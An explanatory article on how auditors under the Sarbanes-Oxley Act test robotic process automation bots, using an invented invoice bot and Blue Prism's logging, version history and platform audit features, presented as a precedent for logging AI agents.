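# Audit trails of robotic process automation bots as a precedent for AI agent logs

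## Software robots and the records that auditors wanted from them

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripted programs, called bots, to do routine office tasks by pressing the same buttons and filling in the same fields on screen that a clerk would. Companies use bots to reconcile accounts, process bills, and copy data between systems that have no other link. The results of some of that work end up in published financial statements. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes public companies answer for the controls behind those statements, so a company that gives such work to a bot needs records that show an auditor what the bot did and who could change it.

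The makers of RPA software now also sell agents, in which an AI model chooses what to click. Whether the bots' record-keeping still works for agents depends on what those records were useful for, which depends on how a bot runs.

### How a scripted bot works

A scripted bot is an RPA program whose developer wrote every step and branch in advance. The developer records a person doing the task or assembles the steps in a design tool, and the result often looks more like a flow chart than code. Most of the script consists of a few kinds of operations. The bot finds an element on the screen, such as a button or a field, by properties like the window's title or the field's internal name, then reads the value there or types one in. It tests a condition and follows the matching branch. When it finishes a case, it takes the next one from a queue, a list of waiting work.

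Take an invented company whose bot enters supplier invoices into the accounting system. Its script runs like this:

1. Take the next invoice from the queue.
2. Type the supplier, invoice number and amount into the entry form, and save a draft.
3. Open the matching purchase order and read its amount.
4. If the invoice is at most 2% over the order, press "Post", which puts it in the accounts.
5. Otherwise, send the draft to a person in accounts payable.
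6. Mark the case as done and go back to step 1.

Invoice 4417 is for $10,250, which is 2.5% over the $10,000 order. The bot may post at most $10,200 against that order, so the invoice goes to a person, who may find that the supplier added freight or billed for something nobody ordered. RPA developers call this an exception because the data broke a business rule and the bot could not complete the case. They use the same word when the accounting system freezes halfway through a form, though an auditor would interpret the two events very differently.

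The bot exercises no judgement about 4417. Given the same script, invoice and order, and screens that work as expected, it will take the same branch every time, and anyone who can read the script can work out which one. Relying on a fixed script also makes the bot brittle. If the accounting system's maker moves or renames a field, the bot may stop until somebody repairs the script.

Step 4 saves labour, but it is also a control because it keeps amounts that nobody agreed to out of the accounts. A company that replaces the clerk who made this comparison with a bot has to be able to show that the control still works.

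### Attended bots, unattended bots and the control server

An attended bot runs in the session of the person who starts it. UiPath, one of the main RPA vendors, advises in its documentation that an attended bot should run under the user's account and have no permissions the user lacks. To show the risk of extra permissions, UiPath gives the example of a bot that both submits and approves expense reports. An employee could start the bot, pause it just after it logs in, and then approve any report by hand.

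An unattended bot runs alone, usually under its own account, when a schedule or an event triggers it. UiPath gives the example of a bot that approves expense reports below a set amount. The bot needs approval rights, so an administrator stores its credentials centrally and the developer only refers to them in the script. This arrangement leaves a record of who manages the password and keeps approval rights from the people who write the bot.

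For an auditor, attended and unattended bots differ in the account named on their entries. When an attended bot types an invoice, the accounting system records the employee's account, just as if the employee had typed it. An unattended bot's entries carry the bot's own account, which is much clearer evidence of who made them, but not quite proof. UiPath notes that users sometimes log in to an unattended bot's machine to find and fix problems, even in production. If they work there under the bot's account, the accounting system cannot distinguish their entries from the bot's. The invoice bot in the example is unattended and has the account AP-BOT.

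A central control server schedules the bots, holds their credentials and collects their logs. UiPath calls its control server Orchestrator, and another vendor, Automation Anywhere, calls its own Control Room. Orchestrator starts unattended jobs, divides work among machines and supplies each machine with a particular version of the script. It also limits access by folder. Before a bot can run a process, an administrator must add the bot's account to the folder containing that process and grant the necessary permissions. Orchestrator typically cannot start attended bots except for debugging, and users start them from the desktop instead.

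The control server is sensitive because a person with enough rights on it could replace the bot's script, change its schedule or widen its access without opening the accounting system.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* after accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302, as codified, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud involving employees with a significant role in them. Section 404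 concerns internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the procedures by which a company tries to keep its financial statements reliable. Management must assess in each annual report whether ICFR was effective at the end of the fiscal year, and the outside auditor must attest to that assessment, but the Act does not specify any fields for bot logs.

Companies need records to support management's assessment of their internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that implements section 404, which FindLaw reproduces as *Internal control over financial reporting*, requires a company to "maintain evidential matter, including documentation" that reasonably supports management's conclusion. The rule lets the company decide what evidence to keep.

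Management wants to say that the company does not post invoices more than 2% over the order without a person's consent. To support that claim, it has to show that the invoice bot's script included the 2% test, that the approved script was the one that ran, that nobody could change it without authority, and that invoices over the limit reached a person. Correct accounts would not establish any of this, since the suppliers may have billed correctly that year. The auditor then tests the controls too, under a standard adopted in 2007 by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Act set up to oversee auditors.

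Some public companies are exempt from the auditor's part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), listed those exempt as of June 2025: companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, companies with less than $700 million if their annual revenue was under $100 million, and "emerging growth" companies for up to five years. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported in September that an SEC proposal, then still awaiting the agency's approval, would extend the exemption to companies with less than $2 billion in public hands. This would free around 1,700 more businesses from attestation, and new listings of any size would be exempt for five years. The change would reduce auditors' demand for bot records, but it would remove only the requirement for an auditor's opinion. GAO notes that all public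 companies must still complete management's own assessment, and they need evidence to support it.

Bots did not fit this system well. Most companies had procedures for approving changes to their accounting software, but installing a bot doesn't change that software. Business staff could also build bots without the IT department, so bots often ran outside a company's usual IT governance, as Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024) observe in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*. Auditors had to get their evidence from other sources, mostly the bot platform.

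### Four records that are easy to confuse

The phrase "the bot's audit trail" covers at least four records, which are kept in different places. Invoice 4417 and the log entries for it below are invented.

| Record | What it covers | What it might hold about invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Run log | What the bot did during one run | At 2:14 a.m. the bot read $10,250 and $10,000, took the "over limit" branch and sent the draft to accounts payable |
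| Platform audit log | What people did to the bot platform, such as editing a bot, starting it or changing permissions | A developer published version 12 of the script in March; an administrator set the 2 a.m. schedule |
| Version history of the script | Each saved version of the script | Version 12 has a limit of 2% |
| Application log | What the accounting system registered | AP-BOT saved a draft at 2:14 a.m.; a clerk approved it at 9:40 |

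The vendors' terminology adds to the confusion. Blue Prism calls the run log a session log, and UiPath's manual for Orchestrator has separate chapters called "Audit" and "Logs".

An example shows why an auditor would want all four records. Suppose that on Monday a developer changes the limit from 2% to 3% and publishes the script as version 13, and that invoice 4417 arrives that night. The invoice is 2.5% over, which is now within the limit, so the bot posts it. The run log shows a successful case, and the application log shows an ordinary posting by an account that has the right to post. Neither shows an error, because the bot followed its script. The version history contains the change, and the platform audit log contains the name of the person who published it. To connect the change with the invoice, the auditor needs to know which version ran on Monday night. If the run log includes a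 version number, the auditor can find this in a minute. If it doesn't, the auditor has to infer the version from timestamps in two different systems, which is reliable only if their clocks agree.

Other failures show up only as a mismatch between the run log and the application log. If somebody learns AP-BOT's password and posts an invoice by hand, the accounting system will contain a posting with no run log. If the bot presses "Post" and the accounting system rejects the entry, a carelessly written script may still log a success, even though there is no posting. The application log is valuable because it comes from a different system, while the run log comes from the software the auditor is checking. The run log also contains only what the platform captures by default and whatever the developer added.

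### The same task, given to a model

The RPA industry is about as old as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Screen scrapers, programs that read data off other programs' screens, existed well before it, but the companies that turned the idea into managed platforms date from the early 2000s. Alastair Bathgate and David Moss founded Blue Prism in England in 2001, with back-office work in mind. Automation Anywhere began in San Jose, California, in 2003 as Tethys Solutions and took its present name in 2010. UiPath followed in Bucharest in 2005. All three have since moved into AI agents. Blue Prism, which the American firm SS&C Technologies bought in 2022, launched a platform in April 2026 that coordinates agents, bots and people.

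A model-driven agent is a program in which an AI model chooses each action from an instruction and what is on the screen, so nobody writes the steps in advance. For the invoice task, the instruction might be to enter the invoices in the queue, compare each with its purchase order, post those that are at most 2% over, and send the rest to accounts payable. The agent's software sends the model the instruction and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as clicking at a certain position or typing some text. The software performs the action and repeats the process with a new screenshot until the model returns a message that the task is finished. The record of a run, called an execution trace, contains the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning text the model produced.

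Invoice 4417 should still reach the same person. The agent may take different steps each night, opening the purchase order first on one run and searching by supplier on the next, and it may well cope with a renamed field that would have stopped the scripted bot. But the 2% limit is now a phrase in an instruction, so an auditor has no script branch to read. The model compares $10,250 with $10,000 internally, if it does so at all.

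The record of the individual run matters much more for an AI agent than for a scripted bot. A scripted bot's run log can contain very little, because a reader who has the script and the two amounts can reconstruct the rest. The closest equivalents to a script that an agent's owner can keep are the wording of the instruction and the model's name and version, and nobody can work out from those what the agent did with invoice 4417.

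## How a Sarbanes-Oxley audit tests a scripted bot

An auditor who has tested the invoice bot's 2% limit once would like to rely on that test for as long as the script stays the same. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for these audits, *AS 2201*, includes a method for this called benchmarking (paragraphs .B28 to .B33 of an appendix). Benchmarking suits ordinary accounting software better than it suits bots.

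### Testing a clerk and testing a program

AS 2201 ranks an auditor's tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking people about a control produces the least and can't support a conclusion by itself. Watching them carry out the control produces more, and inspecting documents produces more still. Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results, produces the most.

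The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the predecessor of AS 2201, has worked examples that closely resemble the invoice task. In one of them, a clerk matches each supplier invoice to the purchase order and the record of goods received before the company pays. The auditor picks 25 payments from January to September and looks for the clerk's initials on the invoices. People sometimes initial invoices after a cursory look, so the auditor also repeats the match for all 25. After one failure, the auditor would look for the cause and test more payments, and would conclude that the control was not effective if there was a second failure.

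The number 25 is only an illustration. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, describes the usual guidance as 2 tests for a monthly control, 8 for a weekly one, and 30 for a control that operates daily or more often. If a control fails on 5% of payments, an auditor who picks 25 at random has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of seeing no failures. With 30 payments, the chance is still 21%. Wolters Kluwer warns that controls with clean samples often turn out to have failed at times, even at large, well-known organizations.

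In a companion example from the PCAOB, software does the matching and the auditor tests each situation once. The auditor tries to approve an invoice that has no purchase order, enter the same invoice twice, exceed the tolerance of 10 pieces or $1,000, and pay a supplier who isn't on the company's list. The software blocks every attempt. The auditor treats one attempt of each kind as enough because a computer operates systematically. But since these tests alone would be poor evidence of how the software works at other times, the auditor also compares the dates the program files were compiled (turned from source code into a running program) with the date of installation, and tests the controls over who can change and use the programs.

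### Carrying last year's test forward

Benchmarking extends this reasoning from one year to the next. Paragraph .B28 of AS 2201 justifies it on the grounds that entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. Unlike a clerk, who may be tired or new to the job, a program is assumed to treat the same input the same way each time. A model-driven agent may not meet that assumption.

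Paragraph .B29 sets three conditions:

1. The company's general IT controls are effective. These are the controls over who can access programs, how people change them, and how the company operates its computers.
2. The auditor continues to test those general controls.
3. The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, meaning the last time the auditor tested it.

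If all three conditions hold, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the earlier tests of its operation, that the control still works. Because of the second condition, the auditor still has to do annual work on the general controls, so benchmarking is worthwhile for a company with hundreds of automated controls on one system but saves little for a company with a single bot. How much evidence the auditor needs for the third condition depends partly on how strong the company's change controls are.

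Under .B31, the auditor decides whether a control suits the method by considering how closely it matches a defined program, whether the application is stable, and whether a reliable report shows when the programs in use were compiled. Under .B32, the method works especially well for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code.

The auditor eventually has to establish a new baseline, but paragraph .B33 sets no interval. The timing depends on the general IT controls, the nature of any changes to the program, related tests, and the consequences of an error. It also depends on whether the business has changed in ways that affect the control. The PCAOB's example is a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts, which stops working when the company starts to record credits (negative amounts) in that file.

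A three-year cycle is common in practice, according to *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, by Toshkoff and Sacramone of the consulting firm Protiviti. SAP is a widely used accounting system. In the first year, the company documents the tolerances in the system's configuration and tests the control on screen with one acceptable transaction and one unacceptable one. In the next two years, it only checks the configuration for changes, provided that the general controls work. Toshkoff and Sacramone recommend a new baseline after any significant configuration change, and say that companies typically can't use the method for high-risk areas such as revenue.

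### The audit of the invoice bot

Suppose the company's fiscal year ends in December, and its invoice bot handles 40,000 invoices a year and has run version 12 of its script since March. The auditor reads the script and then runs test invoices against a purchase order for $10,000, with an employee present in case something goes wrong.

| Test invoice | What version 12 does |
|---|---|
| $9,000 | Posts it |
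| $10,200, exactly 2% over | Posts it |
| $10,201 | Sends it to accounts payable |
| A second invoice for $10,000 against the same order | Posts it |
| A credit of $500, entered as a negative amount | Posts it |

The first three results are right and show that the limit is where management says it is. The last two should worry the auditor, because the script compares each invoice with the whole order, so two invoices for the full amount both pass, and any negative amount is below the limit. The accounting system may catch the second invoice with its own check, as the software in the PCAOB's example did by comparing the total invoiced with each order. If it doesn't, the bot's control operates as designed, but the design is inadequate. An auditor who tests a sample of 25 ordinary postings could easily miss this.

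The auditor next has to show that the tested script is the one the company uses. The version history should contain version 12 as tested, and the platform audit log should show that nobody has published another version since March. The auditor then checks who can publish a script, replace it on the control server, change its schedule, or use AP-BOT's password. If one developer can write and publish a change without approval, the clean change history is much weaker evidence.

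If the company rents its control server as a cloud service, the vendor operates some of the general controls. Under AS 2201, the auditor can use a report from the vendor's auditor as evidence that those controls operated effectively, but only if the report includes tests of their operation and doesn't just cover their design.

If version 12 is still running the following year and the other conditions hold, the auditor can skip the test invoices. The alternative is to check a sample of perhaps 25 or 30 of the 40,000 postings by hand, so the auditor saves at most that much work. The larger benefit is that tests of each branch, together with proof that nothing changed, apply to every invoice that reached those branches, whereas the auditor would have to extrapolate from a sample.

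Mid-year changes complicate this. Suppose the company raises the limit to 3% in September, with proper approval, and publishes version 13. The auditor's opinion on ICFR concerns the end of the year, so the auditor can test version 13 alone if it has been in use for long enough. But the auditor also gives an opinion on the financial statements, and to rely on the limit for the whole year for that opinion, the auditor needs evidence about version 12 as well.

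The bot sent invoice 4417 to a person, so the auditor has to return to sampling and test that person's review as a manual control. In the PCAOB's software example, the auditor selected five weekly reports of unmatched items and repeated the employee's follow-up on several items from each. The auditor also confirmed that one unmatched item was on the report and one matched item was not, because the employee can only review exceptions that appear on the report.

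### Changes outside the script

A bot is very different from the purchased software that .B32 describes. The company buys the platform, but its own staff write the script and can edit it. They may need to edit it often, because a change to a screen can stop the bot. These edits count against the bot on the stability factor, though a repair needn't create much work for the auditor. If the version history shows that a developer only updated the location of the "Post" button, the auditor can rerun five test invoices.

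Changes that leave the script alone are harder to find. Paragraph .B30 of AS 2201 warns that an automated control may depend on related files, tables, data and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. The invoice bot has several such dependencies:

- The developer may have stored the 2% limit as a setting outside the script, so that an administrator can raise it to 3% while version 12 stays in place.
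- An employee who can edit purchase orders can raise the $10,000 order to $10,100. The bot may then post up to $10,302, and invoice 4417 goes through without review.
- An upgrade to the accounting system may put the total including tax in the field from which the bot reads the order amount. With 8% tax, the bot reads $10,800 and its limit becomes $11,016.

The upgrade is the worst of these because it can affect the control without anyone intending it to. A missing field would probably have stopped the bot, but here the bot reads a plausible number and continues. The bot's version history shows no change, and the evidence is in the accounting system's change records, which another team may keep. The auditor therefore has to check settings, order-editing rights and screen changes, as well as the script, to verify that the bot's control is unchanged.

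Sometimes there is no automated control to benchmark. KPMG's handbook *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) explains that companies use automation to process transactions, carry out controls, or both. Processing includes copying values between forms and posting recurring journal entries, while controls include checking data against fixed rules and sending exceptions to the right person. The invoice bot both processes transactions and carries out controls.

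If the accounting system already blocks invoices that are more than 2% over the order, the auditor may test that block and ignore the bot's comparison, because AS 2201 doesn't generally require tests of redundant controls. If the bot only compiles a list of differences for a clerk to review, the clerk's review is the control, but even a careful clerk will miss differences that the bot leaves off the list. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, points out that a control that uses system-generated data depends partly on the controls over that data's accuracy and completeness.

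### Documentation, change control and monitoring

The consulting firm Protiviti recommended in 2018 that companies document a bot's actions down to the keystroke, including how it handles business and technical exceptions. Deloitte's *Financial reporting RPA risks and controls* advises companies to keep the business requirements and design of each automation so that auditors can test it. Auditors need these documents because the script shows only what the bot does. If the script contains a 3% limit but management approved 2%, an auditor needs another document to discover the discrepancy.

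For change control, Deloitte wants companies to track changes around the bot as well as in it, such as system upgrades, new service providers, and altered workflows or schedules. This would catch the change in the tax example if the people who upgrade the accounting system know that a bot reads its screens. Protiviti focuses more on how companies introduce bots. It reports that it is not uncommon for companies to deploy them with default credentials still enabled, and that teams sometimes change a control by accident when they merge several steps into one automated process. If the person who reviews a transaction can also start the bot that initiates it, one person controls both steps. Protiviti gives no figures for how often any of this happens, and both firms sell advice on the subject, but the problems they describe are plausible.

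The Internal Audit Foundation's *Moving Internal Audit Deeper Into the Digital Age* (2020), written with Deloitte, surveyed 64 internal audit leaders. Among those whose departments had reviewed automation or planned to, 90% focused on controls and 65% on the development lifecycle, but only 10% on code. The sample is small, and these were companies' own auditors rather than outside ones. Still, benchmarking a bot depends on somebody establishing what its script does, and few of these departments seem to have examined the code or planned to.

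Both firms also recommend monitoring transaction logs after a bot goes live. Deloitte says that when a bot fails, management should evaluate the nature and size of the failure and any changes in the source data, then consider whether its development procedures also need to change. For the invoice bot, someone might compare the number of invoices in the queue each morning with the number of completed cases in the run log. The company would then be using the log to run a control, and the auditor might want to use the same log to test that control.

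### Whether the log is good enough to use

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor should also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. The rule covers a bot's run log even though a vendor wrote the software that generates it.

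To test accuracy, the auditor can pick cases from the log and compare the amounts with the invoices and orders. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from records outside the log, because a missing entry can't be picked from it. Suppose the bot received 180 invoices from its queue on Monday night, and the accounting system shows 171 postings and 9 drafts from AP-BOT. If the run log has only 178 cases, it is incomplete, even if all 178 are accurate. A log that has all 180 but records only "case completed" for each may still be too coarse to show which version of the bot ran or what amounts it compared.

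The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) revised AS 1105 for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so the changes first apply to calendar-year companies in their 2026 audits. The standard now lists general IT controls and automated application controls among those an auditor tests, where applicable. New paragraph .10A covers electronic information that the company receives from outside and gives to the auditor. The auditor should understand the information's source and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling.

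The PCAOB's examples for .10A include shipping documents and purchase orders. A supplier's electronic invoice fits the same description, and .10A matters here because the invoice bot retypes what the supplier sent. The PCAOB treats some modifications as harmless, such as converting a date from the European to the American format, and contrasts them with improper changes to amounts or quantities. But a bot can get even a date conversion wrong. A European supplier writes April 3 as 03/04, and if the bot copies those digits into an American form, the invoice is dated March 4 and may be recorded in the wrong quarter. The auditor would find this error by comparing the entry with the supplier's original.

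The PCAOB explains that information can be reliable even if the controls over it are ineffective, since the auditor may be able to test the information directly. An auditor could test a bot's run log, for example, by comparing it with the accounting system's own log.

### If developers can switch off or edit the log

Some platforms, including Blue Prism, let developers reduce what the run log captures. If a developer can switch off logging for the step that applies the limit, an auditor can't tell from a missing entry for invoice 4417 whether the bot made the comparison. If developers can edit entries, the remaining ones are weak evidence too. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because under AS 1105 more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. An auditor who has reason to think somebody altered a record should change the planned procedures or add others.

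The auditor can often test a scripted bot without the run log, by using the script, the test invoices and the accounting system's own log. If the developer turned off logging by editing the script, the version history should show a new version, so the auditor will know that the old baseline no longer applies.

If the same developers can alter the version history or the platform audit log, the auditor can't verify that the control is unchanged. The general controls over access have probably failed as well, so the auditor can't use benchmarking and has to test what the bot did during the year. Since the data are electronic, this could mean comparing all 40,000 invoices with their orders, using the order amounts as they stood when the bot read them. The most informative check is whether each invoice more than 2% over its order reached a person. Under AS 2201, an auditor can't infer that a control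 works from finding no misstatements in the accounts.

The auditor must also judge how severe the weakness in the company's controls is, which under AS 2201 depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and on how large the misstatement could be. Another control, such as an independent review of payments, may reduce the severity if it is precise enough to catch a material error. If no other control would catch such an error, the company has a material weakness and management can't conclude that its ICFR is effective, even if AP-BOT posted every invoice correctly.

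## Blue Prism: recording each step of a bot's run

A Blue Prism script is a flow chart made of boxes called stages, and its run log, called the session log, follows the chart stage by stage. Some stages type a value or press a button, and others split the flow. Packt's *Taking a closer look at the toolbox*, part of a textbook on the product, lists two kinds that split the flow, decision stages and choice stages. Choice stages can have more than two exits. Packt's *Decisions* explains that the question in a decision stage always has a yes or no answer. The invoice bot's limit would be a decision stage that checks whether the invoice is at most 2% over the order.

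Most scripts have two layers. The process contains the business logic, such as fetching an invoice and testing it against the limit. Business objects operate particular applications. For example, one object might open a purchase order in the accounting system and read the amount. The process calls the object through an action stage and gets the amount back as an output.

### What the session log contains

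When logging is fully on, every stage the bot passes through adds one entry to the log. Blue Prism's *Data Gateways configuration files*, a manual page on exporting logs to other systems, lists each entry's fields. They include the time the stage started, the session number, the name of the process or object, and the stage's type, ID, result, inputs and outputs. The list has no field for the script's version.

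The entry doesn't name a user or a machine either, but both can be looked up by session number. The session list in Blue Prism's *Control Room* shows each run's process, machine, user, status, and start and end times. A status of "Completed" means the run reached its end, which is weak evidence of what happened to any single invoice.

Blue Prism's *Operational Audit Overview*, written for version 6.7, describes a record of "every button pressed, every piece of data that is read, every decision made". The platform can produce this record, but Blue Prism advises customers not to keep one in production.

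### The settings that control it

Developers choose one of three logging levels for each stage. "Enabled" creates an entry whenever the stage runs, "Errors Only" creates one only if the stage fails, and "Disabled" creates none. Process stages also have an option that keeps the entry but omits its inputs and outputs, which Blue Prism calls parameters. Blue Prism's *Logging Best Practice* points out that a developer can change the logging level of all stages with one command but has to switch off parameter logging stage by stage. A developer could easily miss a stage in a large script.

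According to the same guide, logging is on by default for process stages and off for object stages, but the default has changed over time. In *Session Log Viewer does not show all actions*, Roginer (2022) reported what looked like a bug in version 6.10.4. His bot had typed a printer's name and clicked a button labelled "Weiter" ("Next"), but the log contained the typing and not the click. A Blue Prism employee replied that the platform had stopped enabling logging automatically in version 6.10, and Roginer then found the logging setting.

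An administrator can also override the script's settings for a whole machine:

- "Default" follows the settings on the individual stages.
- "All Stages" logs everything, which helps with diagnosis but may slow the bot down.
- "Key Stages" logs actions, code, navigation, reads, writes, calls to other processes and the start of waits, whatever their own settings. Decisions and choices aren't among the stages it overrides.
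- "Errors Only" suppresses ordinary entries. Mohanty, in *Logging best-practices*, demonstrated this on Blue Prism's user forum with a process that had a single action stage set to "Enabled". After he switched the machine to "Errors Only" and ran the process again, the entry no longer appeared.

A running machine applies a new logging level within two minutes, without a restart. For an auditor, this override is more troublesome than the settings on the stages. An administrator who sets the machine to "Errors Only" turns off the entry for the tolerance test without editing the script, so the script's version history shows no change.

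The gap would still be easy to find. For the Monday night when the accounting system had 171 postings and 9 drafts from AP-BOT, the log should contain 171 "Yes" answers and 9 "No" answers at the tolerance test. If the answers stop at 1 a.m. but the postings continue, somebody has probably changed a setting.

### Why Blue Prism recommends a thin log

Most of Blue Prism's reasons concern the database. Session logs normally go into the same database the platform runs on, and a bot that works all day can fill it quickly. As the database grows, bots slow down and queries time out, which can make processes fail. A very large log can also block automatic archiving, so Blue Prism recommends stopping each bot at least once every 24 hours to start a new log.

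Suppose a full log has 60 entries for each invoice and the bot handles 40,000 invoices a year. The log would grow by 2.4 million entries a year. If it recorded only the fetching of each invoice, the check that there was one to fetch, and the result of the tolerance test, it would grow by 120,000. Logging parameters makes the difference in size larger still, because a single entry may hold a whole table, a long text or an image.

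The other reason is that a bot handling card payments or customer records would copy sensitive data into the log, where more people might be able to read it. Blue Prism accepts case and customer IDs in the log but not personal client information.

For production, Blue Prism recommends these settings:

- Every stage in every object is off or logs errors only.
- Every stage in every process is off or logs errors only, except decisions, choices and the "Get Next Item" action, which fetches the next case from the queue.
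- Parameters are off for all process stages.
- Machines use "Default" or "Key Stages".

Blue Prism says that decisions, choices, errors and "Get Next Item" alone often make "a usable audit trail". But parts of its advice are inconsistent. "Key Stages" would bring back the reads and writes that the first two settings remove, so a company that wants a minimal log should choose "Default". Blue Prism also tells customers to log "Get Next Item" only if the queue item holds no sensitive data. That caution makes sense if the log entry includes the item's data, but the entry wouldn't include it with parameters turned off.

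Companies commonly adjust these settings in stages. Blue Prism describes logging everything in the first week after launch, so that people can audit the early runs, and about half as much in the second week. The full logs from the first week are worth archiving because an auditor can use them to check that the bot follows the chart.

### Reconstructing the run for invoice 4417

The table compares a full log of the invoice with a log under the production settings. Both are invented.

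| Step in version 12 | Full log | Production log |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the next invoice | Invoice 4417, with its data | An entry with a time but no data |
| Type the invoice into the form and save a draft | Each value the bot sent to the form | Nothing |
| Read the purchase order | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Is the invoice at most 2% over? | "No" | "No" |
| Send the draft to accounts payable | An entry for the action | Nothing |
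| Mark the case as done | An entry for the action | Nothing |

Apart from the routine check that the queue wasn't empty, the production log has only two entries, but a reader who also has version 12 of the script can list every step the bot took for 4417, in order. The chart has only one route from fetching an invoice to the tolerance test, and it passes through the stages that fill in the form, save the draft and read the order. If one of those stages had failed, the "Errors Only" setting would have produced an entry. The log records the answer to the test as "No", and that exit leads only to the stage that sends the draft to accounts payable.

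This works only for a fixed script, and only if every branch that matters is a logged stage. If the developer put the tolerance test inside a business object, or wrote it as program code in a code stage, the log under the production settings wouldn't record the test's result for 4417. The reader couldn't tell whether the bot had posted the invoice or sent it to a person. Blue Prism also suggests that logging decisions on the main page may be enough for processes built on its templates. A developer who follows that suggestion should check which page the tolerance test is on.

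An auditor can also check the recorded answer by calculating what it should have been. Invoice 4417 was $50 over the limit, so the right answer was "No". If the log has "Yes", the bot either worked from different numbers or ran a different script.

This check would catch the tax problem. After the upgrade added tax to the order field, the bot answers "Yes" for invoice 4417 while the auditor's calculation gives "No", and the mismatch points to the changed field. But the check only catches it for invoices between the correct limit of $10,200 and the bot's limit of $11,016. An invoice for $9,000 gets a "Yes" whether or not the bot reads the order correctly, so a company with few invoices near the limit could have this problem for months before the log showed a wrong answer.

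A company can close most of this gap by adding one short log entry for each invoice. Developers set parameter logging stage by stage, so they can leave it on for the action stage that returns the order amount and turn it off everywhere else. The auditor could then compare the amount the bot read with the order itself. This departs from Blue Prism's blanket advice, but an order amount is rarely personal data.

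### Finding the invoice that an entry belongs to

With parameters off, the "Get Next Item" entry doesn't contain the invoice number. The auditor has to get it from the queue, where each item can have a key, a status, tags and the case's data. According to Blue Prism's *Work queues*, nobody can change the key after the item is created, so if the company uses the invoice number as the key, the item for 4417 stays identifiable. The status is weaker evidence, because a user can edit it by hand.

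The platform links each item to the session that last handled it. Blue Prism's *Queue management* explains that when a user opens the log from an item, the viewer searches for the right place by comparing the item's finish time with the times of the log entries. Blue Prism calls the match approximate. The right entries should be easy to pick out if the bot handles an invoice every two minutes, but with several a minute, a reader may have to count fetches from the start of the run.

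The link also depends on the queue item still existing. Users and scripts can delete completed items. If the company deletes its queue items every month but keeps its logs for years, it will have thousands of "Yes" and "No" answers that are hard to connect with any invoice. It should keep the items for as long as the logs, or log the invoice number.

A script can also tag an item with the type of exception or an output value, so the developer could have the bot tag invoice 4417 as "over limit". The tag would stay with the invoice in the queue, and the session log wouldn't grow.

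### Reading a log against the script of its day

Suppose version 11, which the company used until March, had a limit of 3%. If invoice 4417 had arrived in February, the limit would have been $10,300, so the bot would have posted the invoice and the log would correctly show "Yes". An auditor who checked that log against version 12 would think the bot had broken its rule. The opposite mistake is worse, because an auditor who checks an April log against version 11 could accept a "Yes" that should have been a "No".

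Process History is designed partly to prevent this. Blue Prism's *Processes* explains that the platform keeps a copy of the process after every save, indefinitely, even if someone later deletes the process. Each copy records the time of the save, the user who made it and a summary of the edit. An administrator or outside auditor can compare two copies side by side, with new stages in green, deleted ones in red and modified ones in yellow. Right-clicking a modified stage lists all its changes. For versions 11 and 12, that list should include the new limit.

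Log entries have no version field, so the auditor has to match them to a version by the date it reached production, which may be days after the developer saved it. Blue Prism customers can build and test a script in one environment and import it into another as a package, and the platform audit log records who imported what. If a run was in progress during the import, the auditor would have to find out which version it used. Stage IDs help with the matching because they appear in both the log and the chart. Blue Prism's *Session Log Viewer* recommends them to advanced users for finding inconsistencies in a process.

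If a developer changes the object that reads the order, the bot may read a different field while the process stays at version 12. Objects have their own change records, so the auditor has to match those to the date of the run as well. The limit may be in an environment variable, a setting stored outside the script. Blue Prism's *Audit Actions and Events*, a list for version 7.1, includes an event for changing such a variable. The event's wording contains the names of the user and the variable but not the old and new values, although the wording for a changed timeout contains both. An auditor could learn that somebody changed the limit in June and still have to look elsewhere for the amount.

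Edit summaries depend on a setting too. According to Blue Prism's overview for version 6.7, users must document their changes at every save. In version 7.1, an administrator can turn this requirement off, but the platform audit log records that they did so.

The comparison tool is also useful for benchmarking, where the auditor has to show that a control is the same as when it was last tested. According to Blue Prism's *Process or business object comparison wizard*, users can compare a process in the database with one stored as a file. An auditor can export version 12 on the day of the test and compare the file with the live process a year later. If the tool highlights no stages, the process hasn't changed. The auditor can repeat the comparison for each object. The comparison only works if the two processes share a history. If a developer rebuilt the process from scratch, every stage would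 show up as deleted or new, even if the logic were identical.

### Who could alter the records

In *Which DB table of BP stores the version history*, Darji asked other users where Blue Prism keeps old versions of a process. They named the table that stores the platform audit log's events. Each change's entry there includes the new script. The session logs are normally in the same database, so anyone who can write directly to it could alter the run log, the version history and the platform audit log together. Only the accounting system's own log would be safe from such changes. The auditor should ask who has that access, and whether any of them also build bots.

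The platform audit log records deletions made through the ordinary screens. When a user deletes or archives session logs, it records the user's name, the number of records and the range of dates. When a user deletes queue items, it records the user and the queue, but the deleted items are described only as "some processed items".

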